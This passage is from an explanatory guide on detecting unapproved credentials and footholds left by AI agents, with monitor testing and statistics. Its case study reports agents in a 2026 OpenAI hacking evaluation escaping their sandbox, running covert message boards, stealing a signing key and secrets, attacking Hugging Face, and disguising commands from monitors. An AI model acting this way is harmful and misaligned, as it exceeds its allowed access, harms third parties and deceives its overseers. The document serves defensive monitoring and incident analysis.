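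If renewal is automatic, however, an agent with a five-minute token can keep its access for years. The persistent state is then the agent's right to renew, so the authorised list should record that right. The entry should expire when the task ends, so that the issuer refuses any renewal after 14:30.

An agent may also crash without reporting that its task is over, while the agents it started keep working. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which stay valid only while the parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. When the proofs stop, the agents it started lose their access after a limited time. This protects against a crash but not against a parent agent that misbehaves and keeps sending proofs.

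Another option is to never give the agent a reusable credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes MiniScope, in which an intermediary holds the credentials and carries out approved requests for the length of a session. The agent has no copy to keep, although it may still use an approved request to create something that persists.

### Ending access before it expires

Suppose a service issues a token that is valid for an hour, and after 40 minutes the operator discovers that an agent has misused it. API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, uses a similar example and notes that OAuth does not notify the services that accept the token. The token will keep working for the remaining 20 minutes unless those services check it with the issuer.

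The OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages that close this gap. It is one of three related standards that the OpenID Foundation approved in September 2025. Another, the Shared Signals Framework, delivers the messages between systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. The sender, usually the company's login provider, pushes each message to the services that have agreed to receive it, and they can then restrict access before the token expires.

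Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, extend the messages to "robotic users" as well as human ones. Four types are particularly useful for agents:

- "Session revoked" means that a login session has ended and the service should no longer accept it.
- "Credential change" reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential.
- "Token claims change" reports a change in what a token asserts, such as the holder's role.
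- "Risk level change" reports that a user, device or session now has a low, medium or high level of risk.

A "session revoked" message can identify a user, a device and an organisation together, and it applies to every session that matches all of them. If the bug-fixing agent has its own identity, the operator can end all its sessions with one message. If the agent uses the developer's login, the same message would also log the developer out, unless the agent runs on a separate machine that the message can specify.

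A continuous monitor can also take events from these messages. A "credential change" message can indicate that a new credential exists, and other message types indicate that a session has begun or that a service has detected its use, which helps the operator keep an inventory of live sessions. The standard's list of credential types covers passwords, PINs, certificates and similar login methods, but not cloud access keys such as K3, so the sender and receiver would have to agree to include them.

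Services also differ in which messages they support. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet security rules, but a product can comply without supporting all three, so a service may ignore the message the operator needs. Even if the service supports that message, sending "session revoked" at 15:05 shows only that the operator asked for the session to end, so the latch should stay set until the service rejects the old session.

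A message that lowers an agent's risk level to "low" shouldn't clear the latch either. It passes on another organisation's assessment, which may have changed only because the agent has been quiet for a while, and K3 could still be valid.

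## Case study: what agents acquired in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, and when it was noticed

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation of how well OpenAI's models could hack, for which OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these evaluations, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

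In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret code. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline, but all the agents could download software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server. They used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and eventually gained control of it.

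### What persisted, and for how long

The table uses the times in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, all in UTC. A pod is a small unit of running software on a cluster, a group of machines managed together.

| State | Acquired | Noticed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two administrator accounts on Artifactory | 26 June, 20:28 and 20:37 | 5 July, 19:50 | 9 days |
| Plugins that could run commands on Artifactory | First ran on 29 June, 04:55 | 5 July, 19:50 | 6.6 days |
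| Second message board | 8 July, 16:01 | By 20 July, when responders disabled 311 repositories | Up to 11 days |
| Access tokens valid for one year | 9 July, 16:03 | No date published | Unknown |
| Use of a stranger's account at an outside storage service | 9 July, 18:59 | 19 or 20 July | About 10 days |
| Control of Hugging Face machines | 11 July, 16:07 | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | Under 2 days |
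| Artifactory's signing key | 13 July, 08:46 | After an alert on 19 July, 12:03 | More than 6 days |
| Administrator access regained with leftover key material | 19 July | After the investigation began that day | Unknown |
| 22 administrator accounts | One on 19 July, 16:48; no other dates published | By 20 July | Up to 8 hours for that one |
| Six pods on OpenAI's cluster | No dates published | By 20 July | Unknown |

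The first delay is the best documented. On 26 June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to turn an ordinary shared login into an administrator's. They created two accounts, one named "karchive7dee-admin", and began installing plugins. Responders discovered this only because the agents' traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July and, while restoring it the next day, they found unauthorised access, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings.

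OpenAI's description of that discovery mentions one unauthorised account, but its timeline lists two, so responders may have overlooked one at first. They took the whole server offline the same day, which made both accounts unusable. If the agents had sent less traffic, the server might have kept running and the accounts could have lasted longer.

### The alert on 27 June

OpenAI had an earlier chance to find the accounts. On 27 June, the day after agents created them, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which services are reachable. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and learned that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

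The response failed even though detection worked. The alert came within about a day and responders correctly identified its source, but the agents kept their access for another eight days. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone listed Artifactory's administrators on 27 June. Such a list would have shown both new accounts.

One likely reason for the decision is that OpenAI had asked these agents to hack. A port sweep is suspicious on an ordinary server but can look like normal work in a hacking test. Comparing accounts with an authorised list avoids having to judge whether activity is part of the test, because no ExploitGym task required a new administrator on the package server.

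In late May, about two weeks after the first message, an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* includes both the May observation and the June alert among the warnings OpenAI failed to act on. The board lasted until 6 July, when OpenAI erased the messages as a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory.

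### Access after the rebuild

The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights. Three attempts to reach the internet through the server failed at 12:56 that day. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

The repair had shut off the known accounts, plugins and route to administrator rights, but not every route out of the test environment. The three failures showed only that those requests did not work. To decide whether to clear an alarm, an operator would have needed to test the server's outgoing connections more broadly before the agents returned.

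Deleting every message during the rebuild also could not remove what the main model had learned. OpenAI had trained this internal research model while the first message board and unintended internet access existed. The company found that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the idea of a second board more obvious to the agents.

On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens and made themselves an administrator token. They also left key material and code for forging tokens in Artifactory storage that anyone with access to the server could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found these files and regained administrator access. These later agents ran on a different internal model, so stopping the original agents would not have prevented the reuse.

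### Five and a half hours on 19 July

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory's access roles. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents acquired much of their most serious access inside OpenAI:

- By 14:43, they had read 956 secrets from a central store.
- At 15:59, they gained full control of a machine underneath Artifactory.
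- At 16:35, they created a pod with access to the machine that hosted it.
- At 16:48, they created another administrator account.

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them, but an operator in this position could no longer assume that the monitor was independent of the agents. The operator would have to replace those credentials and check the monitor's records against another source.

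OpenAI's timeline also records that agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11, before responders began stopping the runs, but doesn't make clear whether agents or staff deleted them. If the pod from 16:35 was among them, it existed for only 36 minutes. In that case, a daily check would probably have missed it, while an hourly check at 17:00 would have found it.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts, terminated six pods and disabled the 311 repositories. At 00:55 they deleted the account created at 16:48 the day before, which had existed for about eight hours. Agents had been able to create administrator accounts since 13 July, so some of the others could have existed for almost a week.

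The clean-up took longer. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster, databases and storage. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down another version that was still receiving a little traffic. Checking the staff report against an independent list of running models might have exposed that version sooner.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

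On the morning of Saturday, 11 July, agents extracted some of Hugging Face's credentials. At 16:07, they first ran their own commands on one of the company's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one pod to having administrator-level access across several clusters. A daily check would have had only about an even chance of running in that time.

The agents also set up access that could persist. A small program on the compromised machines fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. At 22:59 on 12 July, agents enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network. An inventory of network devices could have exposed that machine, but a list of valid credentials would not have shown that agents had copied the credentials.

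Hugging Face's system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals in its security records. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, says the system uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise. The disclosure does not name the signals or give a false-alarm rate, so other operators cannot tell from it how well the method would work for them.

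The disclosure dates detection only to "earlier this week". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give a narrower limit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a joint review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They report that Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, in which the last recovered action came at 14:14 that day. This was 46 hours after agents first ran commands on its machines.

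Hugging Face may not have caused all of the attack's decline. The company counted 7,677 actions on 11 July and 3,892 the next day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They could not establish why, but suspected that an outside process had ended the runs.

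The company removed the agents' footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. The agents' transcripts contain evidence that at least some of this worked. One agent posted on the message board that a Hugging Face token had become invalid, and another received errors and decided to wait because it thought the service was overloaded.

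Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack happened over a weekend, so slow weekend paging may have added to the delay, though the company doesn't say how much.

OpenAI learned of its own role much later. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored at the outside service, and contacted the company again. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

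### What three kinds of check would have shown

The following table is an analysis of what could have happened, not a finding from any of the investigations. The daily inventory runs at midnight UTC and compares Artifactory and OpenAI's cluster with an authorised list. The event rule assumes that complete logs reach a monitor within minutes. The outside check consists of asking other companies about accounts and activity linked to OpenAI.

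| State | Daily inventory | Event rule | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two administrator accounts | Finds both after about 3.5 hours | Finds each within minutes | Nothing |
| Plugins | Finds the first about an hour after it arrives | Raises an alarm on arrival | Nothing |
| Second message board | Finds it if the inventory covers cached directories | Raises an alarm when agents create directories | Nothing |
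| One-year tokens | Finds them after 8 hours if the server lists them | Raises an alarm at issue because of their long life | Nothing |
| Outside storage account | Nothing | Could reveal connections to an unfamiliar service | Finds the files if OpenAI knows where to ask |
| Control of Hugging Face machines | Nothing in OpenAI's inventory | Could reveal unusual outgoing requests | Could match Hugging Face's records to OpenAI's server |
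| Stolen signing key | Nothing, because the original key is still there | Could reveal a token that the server never issued | Could find a copy that agents sent outside |
| Leftover key material | Might find the files if it scans the cache for secrets | Could reveal the new forged token | Nothing |
| 22 later administrator accounts | Finds those that exist at midnight | Finds each within minutes | Nothing |
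| Six later pods | Finds those that exist at midnight | Finds each within minutes | Nothing |

The daily inventory would have helped most on 26 June. A plugin reached the server at 23:01, more than two days before its first confirmed run, so a midnight check could have found it before agents used it. The same check would have found the two accounts nearly nine days before the outage exposed them. An event rule would have been faster, but the daily check would still have uncovered this access before most of the later events.

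These results assume that agents with administrator rights did not hide accounts from Artifactory's own list or interfere with its logs.

The theft of the signing key, like that of any copied key, is harder to detect. OpenAI would have needed to notice the theft itself or compare each token the server accepted with a record of issued tokens. An ordinary list of accounts would have shown only what agents later created with the key.

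With the outside services, it was hard to know whom to ask. The storage account belonged to a stranger, whose login the agents had found in public, so it would not have appeared among OpenAI's own accounts. Much of the traffic also passed through Artifactory, which legitimately contacted outside package services. OpenAI's best opportunity was probably its call to Hugging Face on 17 July, when it could have asked whether any OpenAI addresses appeared in the attack records. But Hugging Face might not have identified the Artifactory name by then.

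### OpenAI's claim about its reasoning monitor

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first leak of production credentials at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement ten days after that.

The claim is plausible because the agents often described what they were doing. One wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and questioned whether this was within its task. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify the records of their actions but made little effort to change their reasoning. A monitor with access to that reasoning would have had many chances to raise an alarm.

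But this is OpenAI's own judgement after the event, not the result of a live test. The company used its knowledge of the incident to improve detection of similar behaviour in its retrospective reviews. It does not say how much of that improvement is in the deployed monitor, or how many false alarms the monitor would have raised on ordinary evaluations. Agents that pursue a different goal or write less openly could also be harder to detect.

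OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

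If each step took its full 30 minutes, a pause would come an hour after the monitor identified the problem. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, so a pause at 13:03 would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, a security tool raised that alert, not a reasoning monitor, so the new limits might not apply to an identical case.

It is less clear whether the new rule would have changed the response to the 27 June alert. Responders knew that agents had caused the port sweep and were using Artifactory in an unintended way. The rule would have required a pause if "false positive" means that the activity did not happen. But if the term also covers real activity that staff consider acceptable in a hacking test, they could have made the same decision. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on which behaviour requires escalation and who can stop a run.

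### What the independent review could confirm

METR and Redwood Research published one joint review. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the second board. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, but their findings still depended on records that OpenAI supplied. They also relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack.

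The review supports the main sequence from 8 to 13 July. Agents set up the board, obtained Hugging Face credentials, ran commands on the company's machines at around 16:00 on 11 July and gained administrator access to Artifactory on 13 July. Hugging Face's own records also place the attack between 9 and 13 July, so the dates don't depend entirely on OpenAI.

OpenAI's account and the review by Wijk and colleagues differ on the timing of the message boards and the number of working credentials. OpenAI dates the second board to 16:01 on 8 July, when an agent created a directory. Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00, after the same agent had spent seven hours testing what it could do with directories. They also found that agents had used another, smaller board earlier that day. For 10 July, OpenAI counts 14 valid Hugging Face user credentials, while the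 review mentions two working ones. An operator revoking access would need to resolve that difference, because revoking only two credentials could leave 12 working.

The accounts also differ on whether agents altered the records that a monitor might use. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which agents had made one command appear to be another. The two findings may concern different runs or logs. The altered commands were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set up the deception were still visible, but a monitor that checked only the displayed commands would have received false information.

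The review offers little independent evidence about the longest delay. Its official scope began on 26 June, but almost all its transcripts came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the scope as 7 to 13 July. The reviewers saw one transcript from the agent that OpenAI believes first gained administrator access, and OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps before the rebuild.

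Under the agreement with OpenAI, the review doesn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's investigation and repairs. It also doesn't cover the events of 19 and 20 July. It therefore doesn't test the claim about the reasoning monitor or confirm that responders found every account. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised these limits and OpenAI's right to remove non-public information. The reviewers said that, except where noted, the removed information wasn't important to their conclusions.

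They were more concerned about their own reliance on AI. There was too much text for people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' conduct too favourably. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a misleading description.

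OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the detailed dates for the June accounts and the July clean-up come from OpenAI. The nine-day delay is embarrassing for OpenAI, so the company had little reason to exaggerate it. The claim that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach favours OpenAI and needs stronger evidence than the company has published.

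## Testing whether the monitor works

An operator can test the monitor by planting harmless versions of dangerous states and recording whether and when the monitor detects each one. This can provide stronger evidence than OpenAI's after-the-event claim about its own monitor.

### Planting the states

The test needs examples of every class on the operator's list, including some in places where coverage is doubtful.

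| Class | Harmless example | Doubtful place to try |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | An access key that can read only one empty folder | A cloud region the company never uses |
| Resources | A job with no end date that costs a few cents an hour | A free-trial account at another provider |
| Footholds | A scheduled job that writes the time to a file | A developer's laptop |
| Stored data and instructions | A harmless memory entry from an unlisted writer | The notes of an agent that few people use |
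| Authority passed to other agents | Permission for a test agent to read the empty folder for longer than the agent that granted it | A service that keeps its own list of grants |

A program should create these items at random times over several weeks, including nights and weekends. Some should stay until the end of the test, and others only five minutes or an hour. The program should also vary how it creates them, using the agent's own tool for some keys and a script for others.

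Someone other than the monitor's designer should choose the planted items, because designers tend to test what they built the monitor to catch (a weakness of the LoopHarness results too). The staff who answer alarms shouldn't know the timetable, and the record of planted items must be kept where neither they nor any agent can read it. Each item needs an expiry date that the service enforces, in case the tester forgets to remove it.

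The program should also create some approved keys and jobs, to measure how often the monitor flags legitimate ones. An alarm counts as correct only if it identifies the planted item, because an alarm about unusual network traffic on the same afternoon may be a coincidence.

### What to measure

Suppose the test has 60 planted items and 200 approved ones. The monitor finds 54 of the planted items and wrongly raises an alarm for 4 of the approved ones.

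- Recall is the share of dangerous states that the monitor finds, here 54/60, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here 4/200, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 54/58, or 93%.
- Detection delay, as before, ends at the first correct alarm. Here it starts when the program creates the item.

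The precision is high only because the tester planted so many items. With 2,000 approved items and the same false-alarm rate, the monitor would raise 40 false alarms, and precision would fall to 57%.

A monitor's average detection delay can mislead when it leaves out the items the monitor never finds. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of monitors that detect changes in AI evaluation systems, reports a setting in which 98% of runs ended without an alarm and the median delay among the rest was 789 steps. The monitor almost never worked, but the median alone would make it seem merely slow. Operators should report both numbers, as the study does.

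The program plants some items late in the test, so the monitor has less time to find them. Suppose it plants ten keys. The monitor finds two after one hour. Four others are still unfound when the test ends, only three hours after they were planted. Of the remaining four, the monitor finds one after five hours and still hasn't found the other three much later. Counting the four late keys as misses would put the share of keys still unfound after five hours at 70%, while leaving them out would put it at 50%.

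The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each key for as long as the tester could observe it. After one hour, 8 of 10 keys had not been found. At five hours, 3 of the 4 keys still under observation had still not been found. The estimated share of keys unfound at five hours is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. This assumes the late keys were no easier or harder to find than the others.

If a short-lived key disappears without an alarm, the tester should record it as a miss once the slowest log has had time to deliver its entries.

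### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and one session in 50,000, or two a day, ends with an unapproved acquisition. A monitor with 90% recall finds 1.8 of them a day on average. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, it also raises about 100 false alarms a day, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. At 15 minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 25 hours a day investigating them.

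In general, if π is the share of sessions with an acquisition, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Better recall would barely help, because a monitor that caught every dangerous state would still have a precision of only 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0018%, or one false alarm in 55,000 sessions.

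This problem is often not visible in published evaluations. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They then tested a detector that gave a hijacked session a higher score than a normal one 87.9% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. That attack rate is still a thousand times the acquisition rate in the example above.

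*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict another model's misconduct. It required a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, assuming that 8% of cases were bad. None of the models it tested met both conditions.

One way to raise precision is to monitor fewer sessions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that checking only high-value decisions makes real attacks a larger share of what the monitor examines. If only 5,000 of the company's daily sessions have permission to create credentials, and both credential acquisitions happen in those sessions, the same monitor would raise about five false alarms a day and its precision would rise to 26%. But the operator would miss an agent that acquired a credential without that permission.

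Comparing keys with an authorised list is less prone to this problem because it counts keys rather than sessions. An outdated entry can cause a false alarm, but the operator only needs to correct it once.

The operator also needs to know whether a false-alarm rate is per tool call or per session. If a monitor examines each call separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, a session with 30 calls has about a 3% chance of a false alarm, provided the errors are independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found that flags cluster within a session, so the rate per call doesn't show how many agents an automatic stop would halt. With the threshold set to halt at most one in twenty harmless sessions, the paper's detector caught only 10 of 38 leaking sessions by the time of the first leak.

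### Requiring a second signal

The company could raise an alarm only when a second monitor also flags the session. Suppose the second monitor has the same recall and false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first's. Both monitors would then flag 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of acquisitions, which is 1.62 a day. Both would wrongly flag the same session once in a million sessions, or about once every ten days. Precision would rise to 94%, but the miss rate would almost double, from 10% to 19%.

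However, two monitors often make the same mistakes. An approved move to new servers creates many keys at once, which could set off both a monitor that follows the provider's log and a model that reads the agent's commands. If the second monitor repeats 30 of the first one's 100 daily false alarms, only 5% of the alarms they both raise are real. Even if it repeats two, more than half of the shared alarms are false.

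The company could instead raise an alarm when either monitor flags the session. If the monitors miss acquisitions independently of each other, recall rises to 99%, but there are about 200 false alarms a day. If both miss the same acquisitions, the second monitor adds no recall.

Most pairs of monitors probably fall between these extremes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared two ways of detecting agents that wrongly claim to have finished a task. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.41, and each method caught some cases the other missed. An operator can use the planted items to measure how much two monitors' misses overlap. If each monitor misses 6 of 60 items independently, they should have 0.6 misses in common on average. If they have five in common, the second monitor is a poor backup for the first.

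### What a clean test proves

Suppose the monitor finds all 60 planted items. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of a perfect result would be (1 − m)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when m is about 4.9%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, but the monitor could still miss one state in 25.

If the monitor catches all n planted items, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is approximately 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 items without a miss. If 60 items are spread evenly over five classes, each class has only 12, and the exact limit for each class is 22%.

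*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports a test of this size for a detector of AI agents that employees run without permission. The detector found all 12 agents and flagged none of the 9 harmless programs. By the same calculation, its miss rate could be as high as 22% and its false-alarm rate as high as 28%. According to the paper, the detector's uncertainty ranges overlap with those of rival detectors that made mistakes, and the test shows where each detector fails but does not rank them.

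False-alarm rates are easier to measure than recall because almost all of a company's ordinary sessions are harmless. In the example, two days of sessions are enough to test for a false-alarm rate of 0.0018%, if someone investigates every alarm.

The 5% limit also applies only to states like those the tester planted. Planting sixty keys at one cloud provider doesn't test whether the monitor would find a scheduled job on a laptop. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero. However, the trained model missed 86% of cases where code cheated its evaluation. Similarly, Abbasi's group found that none of the detectors they trained on one collection of agent runs did better than chance on another.

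### Published measurements

Few published studies test monitors on credentials, resources and footholds. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match, a collection of coding-agent runs in which some agents create secret accounts, mine cryptocurrency, or install scheduled jobs or SSH keys for later access. The main test used 216 runs, half of them dangerous. The researchers generated these runs from incident types they had not used to develop the monitors.

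The evaluation covered four monitors. The first uses a language model to judge each step, the second searches for 847 text patterns, and the third enforces 23 categories of rules. The fourth checks the text patterns first and uses the language model only when the result is unclear. The timing column shows the share of detected runs in which the first alarm came at the dangerous step or within three steps after it. An earlier alarm doesn't count, because the agent had not yet done anything wrong.

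| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Timely share of detections | Precision if 8.1% of runs are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 60% |
| Text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 9% |
| Rules | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 8% |
| Patterns, then language model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 13% |

The text patterns had high recall mainly because they flagged almost everything, and their timing was no better than chance. The rules caught no cases of privilege escalation or resource hijacking. Both methods examined the agent's steps and never read a list of accounts, so these results aren't evidence against comparing accounts with an authorised list.

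The language model did much better, but it would still raise far too many false alarms for the company with 100,000 sessions a day, at about 2,900 for every correct one. It also detected some states later than others. Among the cases it detected, its alarms were timely in all those involving resource hijacking, 89% of those involving hidden footholds and 72% of those involving extra privileges. These differences are uncertain because each class had only about 18 dangerous runs. The runs, which language models wrote, are also tidier than real logs.

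Other tests cover attacks that may leave nothing behind. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic runs. In some runs, a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and in others, an attacker planted instructions in something the agent read. One monitor judged each of the agent's actions in light of everything before it. With false alarms limited to 10%, it caught 94.3% of the split requests and 99.7% of the planted instructions.

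But an alarm can come too early to be convincing or too late to help. Pramod and his co-authors counted how often the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the harmful goal was complete. It did in 95% of runs with planted instructions but in only 43% of runs with split requests, mostly because alarms came too early. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds on the same runs they used for scoring.

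Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how early their detector flagged attacks in 2,082 runs where poisoned tools could pass encrypted pieces of a program to several agents. It flagged 99.5% of 428 successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left in the run, and raised false alarms on about 1% of runs without these pieces. The encrypted text was unusually easy to spot, and the alarms came later when the researchers removed the most obvious clues.

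Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases, mostly question answering, coding and reasoning. Their miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms.

All these tests score a monitor's judgment of a recorded run or answer. None shows whether an operator would find an access key that still works a week after the run ended. Operators can learn that only by running a planted-state test on their own systems, and they will have little history to compare it with because the field is so young. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 209 date from 2025 or 2026.

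Figures from live use are less informative about recall. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and none set off the most severe alerts. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and they could easily overlook a hidden access key.

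### Combining monitors under a cost limit

Having a language model read every session is expensive. At two cents a session, 100,000 sessions a day would cost $2,000. A first check that costs a hundredth of a cent per session could examine all of them for $10 and pass 5% to the language model for another $100. Engineers call this a cascade. Its cost per session is c₁ + βc₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each check on one session and β is the share of sessions that the first check passes on.

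*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier work on a cascade whose first check was a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and whose second was a language model. The cascade achieved most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the classifier alone.

A cascade can't recover an acquisition that the first check filters out. If the first check passes on 95% of acquisitions and the second detects 90% of those it receives, overall recall is 85.5%. In the tests by Felicia and colleagues, the cascade did worse than the language model alone on every measure in the table. Its text patterns could raise an alarm before the language model had checked the session, so many of their false alarms went through. It would be safer if the first check could only dismiss a session or pass it on to the language model.

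Checks that use little compute can work differently from the one that uses a lot. A comparison with the authorised list uses almost none, which leaves the rest for questions that need a model's judgement.

Staff time is usually limited as well. If staff can investigate 20 alarms a day, the company in the example has to choose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below about 0.02%. It then has to measure recall at that threshold, because higher recall is of no practical use if staff can't investigate all the alarms.

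### Decoys and automated probes

A planted-state test describes the monitor during a few weeks. Software and permissions change afterwards, so the operator needs a test that keeps running.

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, looks like a real key but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The idea is older than AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it through fake user accounts, decoy password records that reveal when a database has been stolen, and Canarytokens, an online service that supplies ready-made decoys. Decoys avoid much of the base-rate problem because legitimate work should rarely touch them.

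*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of detection when an agent picks one credential at random from m real ones and k decoys:

P = (k/(m + k)) × (1 − β),

where β is now the chance that the alarm fails. With four real keys, six decoys and a 5% chance of failure, P is 57%. An agent that tried three of the ten keys at random would avoid every decoy only 3.3% of the time.

The calculation fails if the agent can tell which keys are real, and the chance of detection can then fall to zero. A decoy may have the wrong length or prefix, or a nearby script may show which key the company uses. Decoys also detect only the use of a planted credential, so they would have missed the bug-fixing agent, which created its own key.

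Once a day, at a random time, an automated probe tests the monitor by creating a harmless unapproved key and waiting for the alarm. If the alarm doesn't come within the expected delay, the probe alerts the staff, then deletes the key. This test would reveal that a log collector has stopped or that the monitor's login has expired, either of which could otherwise look like a long run of clean results.

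The monitor must not be able to recognise the probes, because making an exception for them would leave its normal detection process untested. Staff could also get used to dismissing alarms as "probably the probe", so the probe program should reveal whether it created the key only after someone has responded. Because the program can create keys, it is also a tempting target. An operator should limit it to harmless permissions and check that every key it created is gone.

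Some probes should test the people too. On 27 June 2026, a correct alert reached OpenAI's responders and they let the run continue.

### A checklist for auditors

1. Ask which services, machines and event sources the monitor covers, then plant a harmless state somewhere that the answer omits.
2. Ask who chose the test cases. If the monitor's designer did, add some of your own.
3. Calculate recall separately for each class, with its 95% limit. Treat a class with no planted items as untested.
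4. Ask for the number of states never found and the longest delay, as well as the median.
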